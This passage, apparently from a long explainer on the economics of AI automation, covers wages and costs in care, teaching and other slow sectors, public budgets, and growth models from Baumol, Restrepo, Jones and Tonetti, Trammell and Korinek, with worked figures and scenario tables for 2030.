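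The same calculation implies that the average wage falls by 89% if σ is 0.2 and by more than 99% if it is 0.1. The extra workers add almost nothing to output, because the remaining tasks already had about as many people as the machines could keep busy. Few people would stay in such jobs if they had savings or benefits to live on. As they left, hours worked would fall but output would barely change, so output per hour would rise back towards the idle case, where it grows by about 8% a year at these values of σ. Mass displacement would therefore leave productivity growth at its usual rate only if people kept working long hours at jobs that add almost nothing.

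## What happens to costs and wages in health care, teaching and other slow sectors?

Whether displaced workers end up in jobs that add almost nothing to output depends on the sectors that still need people. These are most likely to be hands-on care, construction, teaching, hotels and restaurants, and the parts of government that deal with the public in person. AI can do much of the desk work in these sectors, but somebody still has to lift a patient, wire a house or keep order in a classroom.

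The five groups below accounted for about 41% of US jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The grouping is rough because state and local government includes many office workers as well as staff at public schools and hospitals.

| Share of US jobs | 2015 | 2025 | 2035 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private health care and social assistance | 12.1% | 13.7% | 14.5% |
| State and local government | 12.6% | 12.1% | 11.8% |
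| Hotels, restaurants and catering | 8.5% | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| Construction | 4.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Private education | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| All five | 39.6% | 41.4% | 41.9% |

These sectors also take a large share of spending. US health care alone cost 18.4% of GDP in 2025 and is officially projected to reach 20.6% in 2034, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) calculate that public administration, defence, education, health and social work made up 18.3% of the EU economy in 2023.

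In BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), private health care and social assistance supplies 37% of the jobs the US adds by 2035, while office and administrative support loses 752,100 jobs. Home health and personal care aides gain 847,300 jobs, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). But BLS assumes full employment and ordinary productivity growth, and warns that its methods would be unlikely to work if technology advanced much faster than in the past.

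### The pull and the push on pay

In Baumol's model, slow sectors have to match fast sectors' pay, so their prices rise. If real wages rise by 2% a year and nurses' productivity by 0.5%, the real cost of nursing rises by about 1.5% a year, or 16% over ten years. The effect is larger where pay is a larger share of costs. Bastani and colleagues put employees' pay at 78% of costs in European public services and 46% in the rest of the economy.

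Mass displacement pushes the other way. Suppose machines take over a fifth of all US work, none of it in the five groups above, and all the displaced workers move into those groups. The workforce there grows by about half. What happens to pay depends on how many more of these services people want. If labour is the only cost, so that prices follow wages,

new wage ÷ old wage = (demand ÷ workers)^(1/ε)

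Here "workers" is 1.5 times the starting number, and "demand" is how much people would buy at the old price, relative to what they bought at the start. The price sensitivity, ε, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

| Change in real pay in the slow sectors | Demand unchanged | Demand up 20% | Demand up 50% | Demand doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | −56% | −36% | 0% | +78% |
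| ε = 1 | −33% | −20% | 0% | +33% |
| ε = 2 | −18% | −11% | 0% | +15% |

Pay falls unless demand grows as fast as the workforce. It rises or falls most when buyers are insensitive to price, as they often are with medical care.

Demand for health care and education should grow as AI makes the country richer. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of a paper by the economist Pascual Restrepo, cite evidence that people spend more on both, and on entertainment, as their incomes rise. But the extra income has to reach people who will spend it this way, or governments and insurers that will buy care for them.

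The size of the cost saving therefore matters. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, a 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that if AI is going to outperform people at a task, workers should hope it does so by a wide margin. Farm machines made corn so cheap that a pound costs about 10 cents, while a pound of corn chips costs around $4. Most of the difference pays for processing, transport and shops, which still need a lot of labour. A machine that saves 5% displaces as many people as one that saves 90%, but it leaves customers with far less money to spend on other things. So-so automation, which saves little, is thus the kind most likely to push down pay in care work.

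How fast workers move into the slow sectors also matters. If those sectors have to expand their workforce by 50% in ten years, it grows by 4.1% a year. Over forty years, the same expansion requires growth of 1.0% a year, close to the 0.9% that BLS projects for private health care over the next decade. Ordinary growth in demand could absorb workers at that slower pace.

*The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (Autor and Dorn, 2013) examines a slower case, in US local labour markets between 1980 and 2005. Areas with more routine work adopted more information technology, and their low-skill workers moved into service jobs. Earnings in those areas grew at both the bottom and the top of the pay scale, so the newcomers did not drive down pay at the bottom. But this happened over 25 years, and the computers of the time displaced far fewer people than the AI in this example.

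Falling pay slows automation because it reduces the saving from replacing workers with AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that this saving disappears only when the remaining workers' pay has fallen so far that they cost no more than the AI.

### Who can get into the slow sectors?

A displaced accountant could start work as a care aide within weeks but would need years to qualify as a nurse. Suppose half of the slow sectors' jobs require a licence or long training, and displaced workers can enter only the other half, doubling the workforce there. If demand for every service rises by 20% and ε is 1, pay falls by 40% in the jobs they can enter and rises by 20% in the rest.

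Automation can therefore push some wages up and others down in the same hospital. Nurses become more expensive, as in Baumol's model, while porters and cleaners face competition for their jobs from former office workers. Licences protect their holders' pay, but they also keep the price of the service high and crowd other workers into fewer occupations.

AI could lower the barrier by making skilled work easier to learn. Research summarised in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) found that automating the expert part of a job opens it to more people and lowers its pay, while automating the inexpert part does the reverse. If AI took over nurses' paperwork, their remaining work would be more specialised and better paid. If it took over most of a doctor's judgement, many more people could do the rest of the job, provided the licensing rules let them. Nurse practitioners already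 do some of the work that used to need a doctor, and BLS expects their number to grow by 41% in ten years, faster than any other occupation.

### Restrepo's model: how high can pay go?

In Baumol's model, pay in slow sectors rises for as long as productivity grows elsewhere. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that advanced AI would cap this pay. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power ("compute"), and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Some kinds of work need far more compute than others.

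Restrepo uses "bottleneck" in a stricter sense than most economists. He means work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, and whose value otherwise rises without limit. His examples include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy and advancing science. He calls the rest supplementary work, meaning that the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests that it might include hospitality, the arts and customer support.

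Restrepo proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would hold everything else back. People may still do such work, but their pay then depends on how much compute they save:

hourly wage = value of one unit of compute × units needed to copy an hour of the person's work

Suppose a unit of compute adds $2 to output, and a machine uses 30 units to do an hour of an electrician's work. The electrician then earns $60 an hour. An electrician who asked for $70 would lose the work to the machine.

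Suppose the economy has 100 people like this, who together are worth 3,000 units of compute. If it also has 3,000 units of compute, workers receive half of all income. With 300,000 units, they receive about 1%. They still earn $60 an hour, but losing their work would now shrink the economy only slightly.

The cost of automation also limits pay for supplementary work. If a machine could do an hour of a waiter's work for $40, restaurants that still employ waiters must be paying them less than $40 an hour. Pay in slow sectors can therefore rise only until it reaches the cost of the machine, and the relative price of their services stops rising for the same reason.

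If compute is scarce during the transition, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and AI's abilities limit automation instead, pay can jump. People whose skills AI can't yet copy earn a large premium, which disappears once AI can do all their tasks. Someone who retrains as an electrician because the pay is rising might qualify shortly before it falls.

Restrepo also shows that total wages end up at least as high as in a world without AI. He imagines a small group of workers who leave to produce things in the old way. They could always earn their old wages by doing this, so an efficient economy must pay them at least as much to stay. He assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If the group also needed land, it would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Thompson and colleagues add that the comparison is with an economy that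 has no automation. Today's workers already use many machines, and it is unclear whether they would gain from the move to full automation.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, asks what changes if AI can never do some physical work. Moravec's paradox is that reasoning needs fairly little computation, while the seeing, moving and handling that people do without thinking need enormous amounts. If essential physical work always needs a person, and people spend a constant share of their money on it, that share always goes to workers. With half of spending on physical work, the labour share settles at 50% and wages rise in step with output. If physical and mental work are complements (σ below 1), the labour share rises further.

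Bara also gives an example in which machines can take over mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work after 92, if physical work takes ten million times as much compute. These dates are unreliable because the example treats an estimate of the world's AI capacity per second as the total for a year, and has only half a million full-time workers. Correcting the capacity figure alone brings the automation of physical work forward to about year 6, and a realistic number of workers would delay it again.

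The two models give opposite forecasts for a care worker's pay because one assumes that a machine can do the job at some finite price and the other does not. Even if a machine can do it, the price may stay too high to replace workers for a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if automation became 50% cheaper every year.

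### Can AI make the slow sectors faster?

AI could make hospitals and schools more productive without replacing nurses and teachers, because both also do a lot of paperwork. Suppose paperwork is a fifth of a hospital's costs and AI halves it. The hospital saves 10% once. If its other costs keep rising 2% a year faster than prices elsewhere, its total costs relative to those prices are back where they started after six years. AI would have to produce new savings every year to keep hospital costs from outpacing other prices.

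Evidence of large-scale gains from AI is still weak. According to Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025), clinics were already gaining from AI in administration, note-taking, triage and reading scans, but the effect on the wider economy was hard to find. British health care was still less productive than before the pandemic, despite bigger budgets. A shortage of beds or staff can cancel the benefit of a faster diagnosis, because the patient still has to wait for the next step.

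Employment in health and social care has grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the US, Britain and Japan since the end of 2023, according to Haver Analytics. Ageing populations and treatment backlogs explain much of this growth, so it doesn't show that AI is pushing people into care. But as the sector's share of employment rises, economy-wide productivity growth depends more on whether AI can raise productivity there.

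Making a task cheaper can raise the total bill. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 scans at $100 each and treats the 100 patients who turn out to be ill for $5,000 each, at a total cost of $600,000. AI then halves the price of a scan, and doctors order twice as many. They find 20 more patients to treat, who may be much better off as a result, but the total cost rises to $700,000.

Recent US health spending has grown mainly because people are using more care. It rose by 7.3% in 2025, the third year in a row above 7%, according to the American Hospital Association. Its summary of the official analysis puts growth in health prices at roughly 2.5% a year and attributes the faster growth in spending to greater use of care. Cheaper paperwork would lower prices a little, but it wouldn't reduce the demand for treatment.

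AI tutoring could give every pupil individual help, which few families can afford from a human tutor. But a school that buys the software still needs an adult in each classroom. If a teacher costs $80,000 and has 20 pupils, teaching costs $4,000 a pupil, and software at $200 a pupil raises that to $4,200. The school saves money only if it uses the software to run larger classes. With 25 pupils per class, the cost falls to $3,400 a pupil.

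If pupils learn more in classes of the same size, the official figures may miss the gain, because national accounts usually value public services at what they cost to provide. Governments may also have less to gain from AI than private firms do. Bastani and colleagues cite a study in which AI had less potential to raise efficiency in Swedish welfare services than in the rest of the economy, though the gap narrowed between 2013 and 2022.

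### Rules and the wish for a person

Some work will stay with people because the law requires it. Silicon Continent gives several European examples. Aviation rules require pilots on the flight deck even though an autopilot can handle most of a flight, and the EU's regulator has halted progress towards single-pilot flights. Financial firms must let people supervise and shut down trading programs. Human inspectors check food production at every stage. Each process can run only as fast as the people overseeing it.

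Other rules protect existing jobs. A Spanish firm that dismisses a large group of workers must give them 20 days' pay for each year of service and fund at least six months of help with finding new work. In Germany, guidelines for using AI in recruitment need the works council's approval, and some AI projects have stalled for months during negotiations. Such rules slow displacement, which reduces the downward pressure on pay in care and hospitality, but they also delay the savings that would fund more of those services.

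Silicon Continent argues that many requirements for human oversight serve no safety purpose. Its examples show that these rules exist, but not how much growth or how many accidents they prevent. Legal bottlenecks may be less durable than physical ones, because a government can change a rule much faster than engineers can build a robot nurse, but the rules will last as long as voters and professions want them to.

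Customers may also prefer a human provider. Restrepo doubts that this preference would last if AI were good enough. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and matches the best in the world, and asks whether people would still insist on a human one. Thompson and colleagues reply that some services are valuable because a person provides them. Sports spectators, for example, care about the athletes' struggle and achievement, so nobody would watch machines play in the same way.

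Both could be right about different services. Patients mostly want to recover, so a better result could outweigh the loss of human contact, whereas concertgoers and sports fans pay to see the performers themselves. If demand for human performers grows with income, it can support well-paid jobs even when machines are technically better. But people may mostly want to see the best athletes and musicians, which would leave little demand for the rest.

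### Public budgets

Governments buy many of the slow services and pay for them largely by taxing wages. Automation can therefore strain public budgets both by raising the cost of nurses and teachers and by moving income from workers to the owners of capital, who usually pay lower tax rates. Bastani and colleagues estimate that the average tax rate in the EU is 37.0% on labour income and 19.6% on capital income.

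Bastani and colleagues model an economy in which machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, with an initial cost saving of 20% in both. They assume that everyone stays employed, tax rates don't change, and firms can rent as much capital as they want. The results depend on whether governments expand public services as people demand more of them.

| Effect on the EU | Services grow with demand | Services stay the same size |
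|---|---|---|
| Output | +12.3% | +14.0% |
| Deficit: weaker tax revenue | +0.79 points | +0.91 points |
| Deficit: spending on services | +0.09 points | −2.45 points |
| Deficit: total | +0.87 points | −1.54 points |

The deficit excludes interest payments, and the points are percentages of total value added. If services grow with demand, the deficit widens even though the economy is 12% larger. The cost disease accounts for only a tenth of the widening, because wages rise by 2.8% and the cost of providing a given public service rises by 1.5%. Nearly all of the widening comes from taxing capital less than labour. Public services could grow by 7.3% without widening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

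Automating public services faster doesn't stop the deficit from widening. When machines take over as many tasks in public services as in the private sector, the deficit widens by 0.92 points instead of 0.87. Each service costs less, but the economy also grows more, people want more services, and the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital.

The result also depends on who owns the machines. If foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds and pay no tax on it in the EU, the deficit widens by 2.9 points, whether or not services grow. Governments could offset some of the pressure by letting pensions and other cash benefits rise with prices or wages instead of GDP. If benefits rose with prices, they would shrink by about 2.0 points of value added, more than enough to cover the 0.87, but pensioners would get a smaller share of a richer economy.

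The model leaves out unemployment, which could matter much more. The same EU figures allow a rough comparison. If all wages fall by 10% while output stays the same and the private sector's savings go to capital owners, governments lose 1.9 points in taxes on wages, gain 0.7 in taxes on capital, and save 1.4 on the pay of their own staff. The deficit narrows slightly because nurses, teachers and other public employees earn less. If machines instead replace private-sector workers who earn a tenth of all wages, and those workers stay jobless on benefits worth half their old pay, governments lose the same 1.9 points and gain 1.0 from capital. But they also pay 2.6 points in benefits and save nothing on staff, so the deficit widens by 3.5 points.

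## When would the bottlenecks stop holding growth back?

Nursing and teaching hold growth back only while people have to do most of the work in them. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, extended Baumol's idea from sectors to the tasks that AI might take over. They argued that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is essential but hard to improve. Bottlenecks can then keep growth ordinary through decades of automation. But if AI takes over every task in both production and research, the growth rate can keep rising until, in theory, income becomes infinite at some date.

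### Three long-run cases

Jones and Tonetti build on that argument (Charles Jones co-wrote both papers). In their model, growth in the very long run depends on what happens to the last few human tasks.

| The last human tasks | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines never take over some of them | Falls to zero | Falls to the pace at which people improve |
| Machines take over all of them by some date | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
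| Their share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Settles at about 36% | Depends on how much growth speeds up research |

Suppose tasks that make up 5% of costs always need a person. If σ is 0.3, the weak-link formula implies that free and unlimited machines for all other tasks would raise output to 3.6 times its starting level. Output could then rise further only if people did more of the remaining tasks or did them better. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year. At that pace, output per hour doubles every 139 years, compared with every 35 years at 2%.

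Output rises 3.6-fold if nobody joins the people already doing the last 5% of tasks. If workers receive two-thirds of income and all earn the same, about one worker in 13 does those tasks at the start. If everyone else moved to them, they would get about 13 times as much labour. Labour would be the only scarce input, so output would rise 13 times further, to 48 times its starting level. Output per hour rises 48-fold whether the other workers move or stay idle. That is about 8% a year over fifty years, or 3.9% a year over a century. A permanent bottleneck therefore guarantees slow growth only after this rise, and growth can be very fast until then.

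If machines take over every task, they can make more machines without any workers. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, firms invest 20% of output, the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5% of it wears out each year. Capital therefore grows 20 ÷ 2.5 − 5, or 3%, a year. Once output depends on capital alone, doubling machines' productivity doubles what the same capital produces. Capital then grows 11% a year, and 27% after another doubling. Growth explodes because better machines raise the growth rate itself.

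When the human share only shrinks towards zero, growth depends on how fast it shrinks. Let x be the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. As long as capital's share of income stays stable,

growth in output per hour ≈ baseline growth + x ÷ (1 − σ)

As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on the remaining ones, so each gets more labour. With σ at 0.3, a 1% reduction in human tasks raises output per hour by about 1.4%. For US business since 1950, the formula gives −0.1 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or 2.3% a year. Jones and Tonetti derived the −0.1 from this same equation, so the match with history does not test the formula. It is more useful for estimating how faster automation would affect growth.

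If machines took over 2.2% of the remaining human tasks each year, roughly the pace that counts as large-scale, output per hour would grow by 3.0% a year. Under Jones and Tonetti's other assumptions, it would grow by 2.8% a year if σ is 0.1, and by 4.2% if past automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated. In this model, large-scale automation brings roughly the growth that counts as rapid if investment keeps up. For output per hour to grow by 10% a year, machines would have to take over about 7% of the remaining tasks each year, four times the pace since 1950.

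### Simulating the next decades

Jones and Tonetti's full model adds a feedback loop in which higher output funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They simulate the economy from 2020 with machines improving faster than people by either 3.6% a year, as in US business since 1950, or 9.5% a year, as in the computer industry.

The figures have changed between versions of the paper. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti put income per person in 2060 at 19% above a path of steady growth. They cut this to 13% in March, and Jones's May slides gave 15%. Jones and Tonetti released the paper as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in November.

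| | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Past patterns continue: growth in 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Past patterns continue: income in 2060, compared with steady growth | +13% | +15% |
| Everything improves like computers: growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Everything improves like computers: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Everything improves like computers: income in 2040, compared with steady growth | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

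If past patterns continue, the three long-run cases look almost the same for the next 75 years. Whether a kindergarten class will always need a human teacher, for example, would make no visible difference to growth this century, because people would still be doing so many other tasks.

If the whole economy improves like the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Income can't really become infinite, but the date marks when bottlenecks stop holding back growth in the model. In the March version, growth on this path is already 4.2% in 2020. US output per hour has grown by only 2.3% a year since late 2019, so a path like this would have to start later. It also involves far more automation than in the past, with machines taking over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year at the start, or about a third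 in a decade.

Even then, the explosion takes decades. Jones and Tonetti approximate it with a single equation in which each doubling of output slightly more than doubles the growth rate. With growth starting at 4.2%, output doubles in about 12 years, then in six, then in three. The doublings keep getting shorter, so output becomes infinite after 23 years. In the full simulation, this takes almost 40 years because the economy also has to build up its capital.

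Growth explodes if a 1% rise in output eventually raises output per person by more than 1%, through the research and investment it pays for. Jones and Tonetti put this figure at 0.95 if past patterns continue and 2.06 if everything improves like computers. If the population grows by 1% a year, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year with a figure of 0.95, 9% with 0.90 and 4% with 0.80. The differences between these long-run rates matter little for the next few decades, because the economy approaches them so slowly.

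In his journal essay, Jones allows for growth above 5% a year once AI has automated nearly all the weak links. He has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026 but finished the essay before the company approached him, according to the author's note in a Chinese translation (冷眸, 2026, *AI与我们的经济未来*).

### Can copies of AI workers break the bottleneck?

Erdil and Besiroglu think growth about ten times as fast as today's is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, though they do not think high confidence is justified. Their argument starts from the fact that firms can copy AI workers. A richer country can build more factories, but it can't quickly produce more people. If AI can do people's work, the country can build more computers and run more AI workers on them. Doubling both the workers and the machines doubles output, and better ideas raise it further. The country can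 then invest the larger output in another, faster round of expansion.

Copying AI workers helps only with tasks that AI can do. If 5% of tasks always need a person and the displaced workers stay idle, a billion extra AI workers cannot raise output above 3.6 times its starting level. If no task needs a person, copying removes the last limit on labour. The argument is therefore strong about the effects of full automation, but it gives no reason to expect full automation soon.

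Coey suggests adding a digital workforce, with its own productivity and investment, to Jones and Tonetti's model. The model already has something similar, because machines can fully replace people at any task where they are cheaper, and firms can build as many machines as they can afford. A separate digital workforce would change the forecast if it took over human tasks sooner than other machines do. If it only did already automated tasks more cheaply, it would add little, because those tasks are no longer scarce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly distinguishes, in AI research, between making AI more efficient and making it capable of more tasks, and measures progress in capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

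Once people are no longer a bottleneck, other inputs could become one. Conversable Economist mentions natural resources, and the time that organisations and politics need to adapt. Suppose natural resources make up 5% of costs and their supply is fixed. With σ at 0.3, they would cap output at 3.6 times its starting level, as the human tasks did. Displaced workers could not make more natural resources, but machines could raise the cap by using them more efficiently, as farmers have done with land.

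### Would research go where the bottleneck is?

Firms would have a large incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks, as Coey expects. When a group of tasks makes up 5% of costs, doing them 1% better adds 0.05% to output. Once everything else is nearly free, those tasks account for almost all spending, and the same improvement adds almost 1%.

But research on human tasks has offered a large reward for a long time. Since 1950, workers have received an average of 65% of US business income, yet their progress at individual tasks appears to have been close to zero. Research aimed at expensive labour has mostly succeeded by automating tasks, which Jones and Tonetti already count in their estimate of 1.7% a year. To change the forecast, research would have to find ways around the remaining tasks faster than it has in the past. Health care is a discouraging example because it still depends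 on hands-on work despite high US spending.

AI could make the bottlenecks less likely to hold growth back by learning from the people who do the remaining tasks. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes the possibility that, if data keeps improving AI systems, bottleneck work faces the highest risk of automation, which could lead to runaway growth. People who moved into these jobs for safety would then lose them too.

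Coey also doubts that research will keep working as it did before AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, ideas get harder to find. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, the economy needs eight times as much research spending to keep ideas growing at the same rate. If AI helped scientists find and combine earlier work so that they needed only four times as much, the feedback figure would rise from 0.95 to 1.43, and growth would explode even if automation otherwise followed past patterns. Cutting the requirement to about seven times would be enough to raise the figure above 1.

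This seriously weakens any claim about the very long run, but it matters much less for the next few decades. In Jones and Tonetti's single-equation approximation, growth that starts at 2% with a feedback figure of 1.43 explodes after about 116 years.

Coey's remaining concern is that the model lumps AI research together with all other research, so it can't show what happens when AI improves AI. That feedback loop could be much faster than the one through the whole economy, but research has weak links of its own. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the effect depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how well it performs them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Under the weak-link formula with σ at 0.3, free and unlimited AI for tasks that make up half of research costs would raise research output by only 35%. The other half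 might include running experiments and deciding which results to trust.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

### How soon could the last tasks go?

The blogger Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical person at physical work by around 2030. After that, σ between human tasks and machine tasks would no longer matter, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

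Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a similar answer if the robots arrive that soon. By their estimate, people still did 19% of the original tasks in 2023. For that share to fall to 1% by 2040, machines would have to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks each year, ten times the pace since 1950. The formula then gives growth of about 25% a year, assuming firms can build the machines fast enough.

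The disagreement is therefore mostly about robots. Bayesian Investor relies on the rapid increase in the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, and assumes physical work will follow the same pattern. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Driving is only one physical task, and many companies have worked on it. Newer robots learn more generally than early self-driving cars did, so they may not take as long, but a trend in computer work is not enough to support the assumption that they will do nearly everything by 2030.

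In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, which would still be rapid compared with the past seventy years.

### Full automation with slow GDP growth

GDP could grow slowly even if machines did everything. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, has constructed an example in which new goods have this effect. The result depends on how statisticians calculate real GDP growth. They weight each good's growth by its share of spending, as in the formula for Baumol's sectors, and keep updating the weights, a method called chain-weighting.

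In the example, the population is constant and people consume everything they make. At first there is only an old good. Each doubling of it adds the same amount to people's satisfaction, so further units matter less and less. Later there is also a new good, and each extra unit of that adds as much as the one before:

satisfaction = ln(old good) + new good

Output of the old good grows by 2% a year until year 0, when each person has one unit. Machines then take over all production and make the new good possible, at the same price as the old one. For the next 14 years, productivity grows by 30% a year for both goods. At equal prices people want only one unit of the old good, so they spend all their gains on the new one. By year 14, each person has one unit of the old good and 66 of the new. From then on, productivity doubles every year for the old good and stops growing for the new one.

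| | Growth of the old good, a year | New good, per person | Old good's share of spending | GDP growth, a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | 2% | None | 100% | 2% |
| Years 0 to 14 | 0% | Rises from 0 to 66 | Falls from 100% to 1.5% | 30% |
| After year 14 | 100% | Stays at 66 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

After year 14, the price of the old good halves every year and people buy twice as much of it, so it stays at 1/67 of spending. GDP therefore grows by 100% ÷ 67, or 1.5%, a year. The US method, which combines each year's old and new weights, would give about 1.1%. Ten years later people have 1,024 times as much of the old good, but GDP is only 16% higher. Measured at year 0 prices, when the two goods cost the same, GDP would be 16 times as high.

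Without the new good, measured growth would have risen from 2% to 30% and then to 100%. The invention makes everyone much better off but reduces measured growth below its rate before automation. In Baumol's model, existing services that machines can't improve slow growth down. In Trammell's, machines could make every good that existed before automation in enormous quantities, and growth could still be slow if people had moved on to newer goods that improved slowly.

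The example only weakly supports the forecast of mass automation with ordinary growth, because GDP rises 67-fold in the 14 years before growth slows. Growth would stay ordinary throughout only if people spent nearly all their money on the new goods from the start. If output of the old goods grew by 30% a year and output of the new ones didn't grow at all, the old goods would have to receive less than about 7% of spending to keep GDP growth below 2.2%. The new goods would also have to be hard to improve in an economy where machines do all the work, which might be true of something scarce, such as land in a popular place. Trammell thinks that advanced AI would much more likely than not eventually push world growth above 10% a year. He doesn't consider the example a strong reason to expect slow growth, but it does show that full automation need not lead to fast growth.

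There is some evidence that GDP has already missed large gains from new goods. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich and died of an infection in 1836. No amount of the goods of his time could have replaced a medicine that nobody had invented. Trammell and Jones estimate gains in living standards from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. They find that the well-being an American can expect over a lifetime may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with a rough doubling by conventional calculations. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumed interest rate. If that rate were four percentage points higher, well-being would appear to have fallen by more than half.

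Trammell's example is also about GDP rather than output per hour, and full automation would probably reduce working hours. If hours worked halved over the ten years in which GDP rose by 16%, output per hour would rise by 132%, or 8.8% a year.

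## What do models that include job loss project for 2030?

In the calculations so far, displaced workers either stay idle or move straight into other jobs. In practice they have to look for work, and the search takes longer when they need a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues include this search in a model of the US economy up to the start of 2030, so the same equations determine both unemployment and growth.

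Anthropic published the paper through its Anthropic Institute in September 2026 and has an interest in the answer, but Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. Co-author Peter McCrory calls the scenarios "not predetermined" in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

### How the model works

The model counts each performance of a task separately, since a law firm might use AI for one contract review and a person for the next. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5 throughout, even between those two reviews. That is odd if the reviews are equally good, but it matters less than it otherwise would because each scenario fixes in advance how widely firms use AI.

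In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of the work people do by 2030, and firms use it for 40% of that work, or 12% of the total. AI raises productivity by 57% wherever firms use it. It replaces workers in three-quarters of cases and assists them in the rest. For every four tasks that machines take over, people gain one new task.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) employ 62% of workers, and AI affects only this group. The rest work in construction, transport, cleaning, catering and similar jobs. The split is crude. Korinek and colleagues count nurses as cognitive workers, but the web page that presents the model, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, lists nursing among the jobs that displaced coders might move into.

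Three frictions slow the adjustment:

- Cognitive pay falls slowly. Each year it closes half the gap to the level at which firms would employ everyone attached to those occupations, and until then firms lay people off.
- Changing occupation is hard. In normal times about one in seven people who find a job moves between the two groups. In the extreme scenario, searching in the other group is only a quarter as effective as it usually is.
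- Capital is slow to expand. The country has 3% more machines, buildings and software for every 1% rise in the cost of renting them.

AI also speeds up research in the model, but this adds little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6% larger than it would be without AI.

### Three scenarios

All the scenarios start from mid-2026, when, by the paper's estimates, AI performed about 1.4% of people's work. Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year.

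| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work that AI performs | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work in which AI replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output per employed worker, compared with no AI | – | +1.7% | +9% | +45% |
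| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The row for output per employed worker shows GDP divided by employment, using the paper's figures for both. These figures imply that output per worker grows by about 2% a year from mid-2026 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 12% in the extreme one.

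In the substantial scenario, which is the most useful test of the popular forecast, machines have taken over about 9% of people's work by 2030, up from about 1% in mid-2026. That is a little over 2 percentage points a year, roughly the pace that counts as large-scale automation. Output per worker grows at about twice its usual rate.

In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. About 13 of every 100 people in the labour force leave cognitive jobs, and by 2030 around five of them have found other work and eight are unemployed. The labour share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Holding cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would require annual transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare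 combined.

### Why job loss and growth rise together

AI doesn't change how many workers it takes to build a house in this model. The number of builders and other non-cognitive workers that the economy needs therefore depends only on how much it produces and what those workers cost. Once workers have finished moving between occupations, and measuring everything against the path without AI,

growth in other occupations' jobs ≈ growth in output per worker − σ × growth in wages

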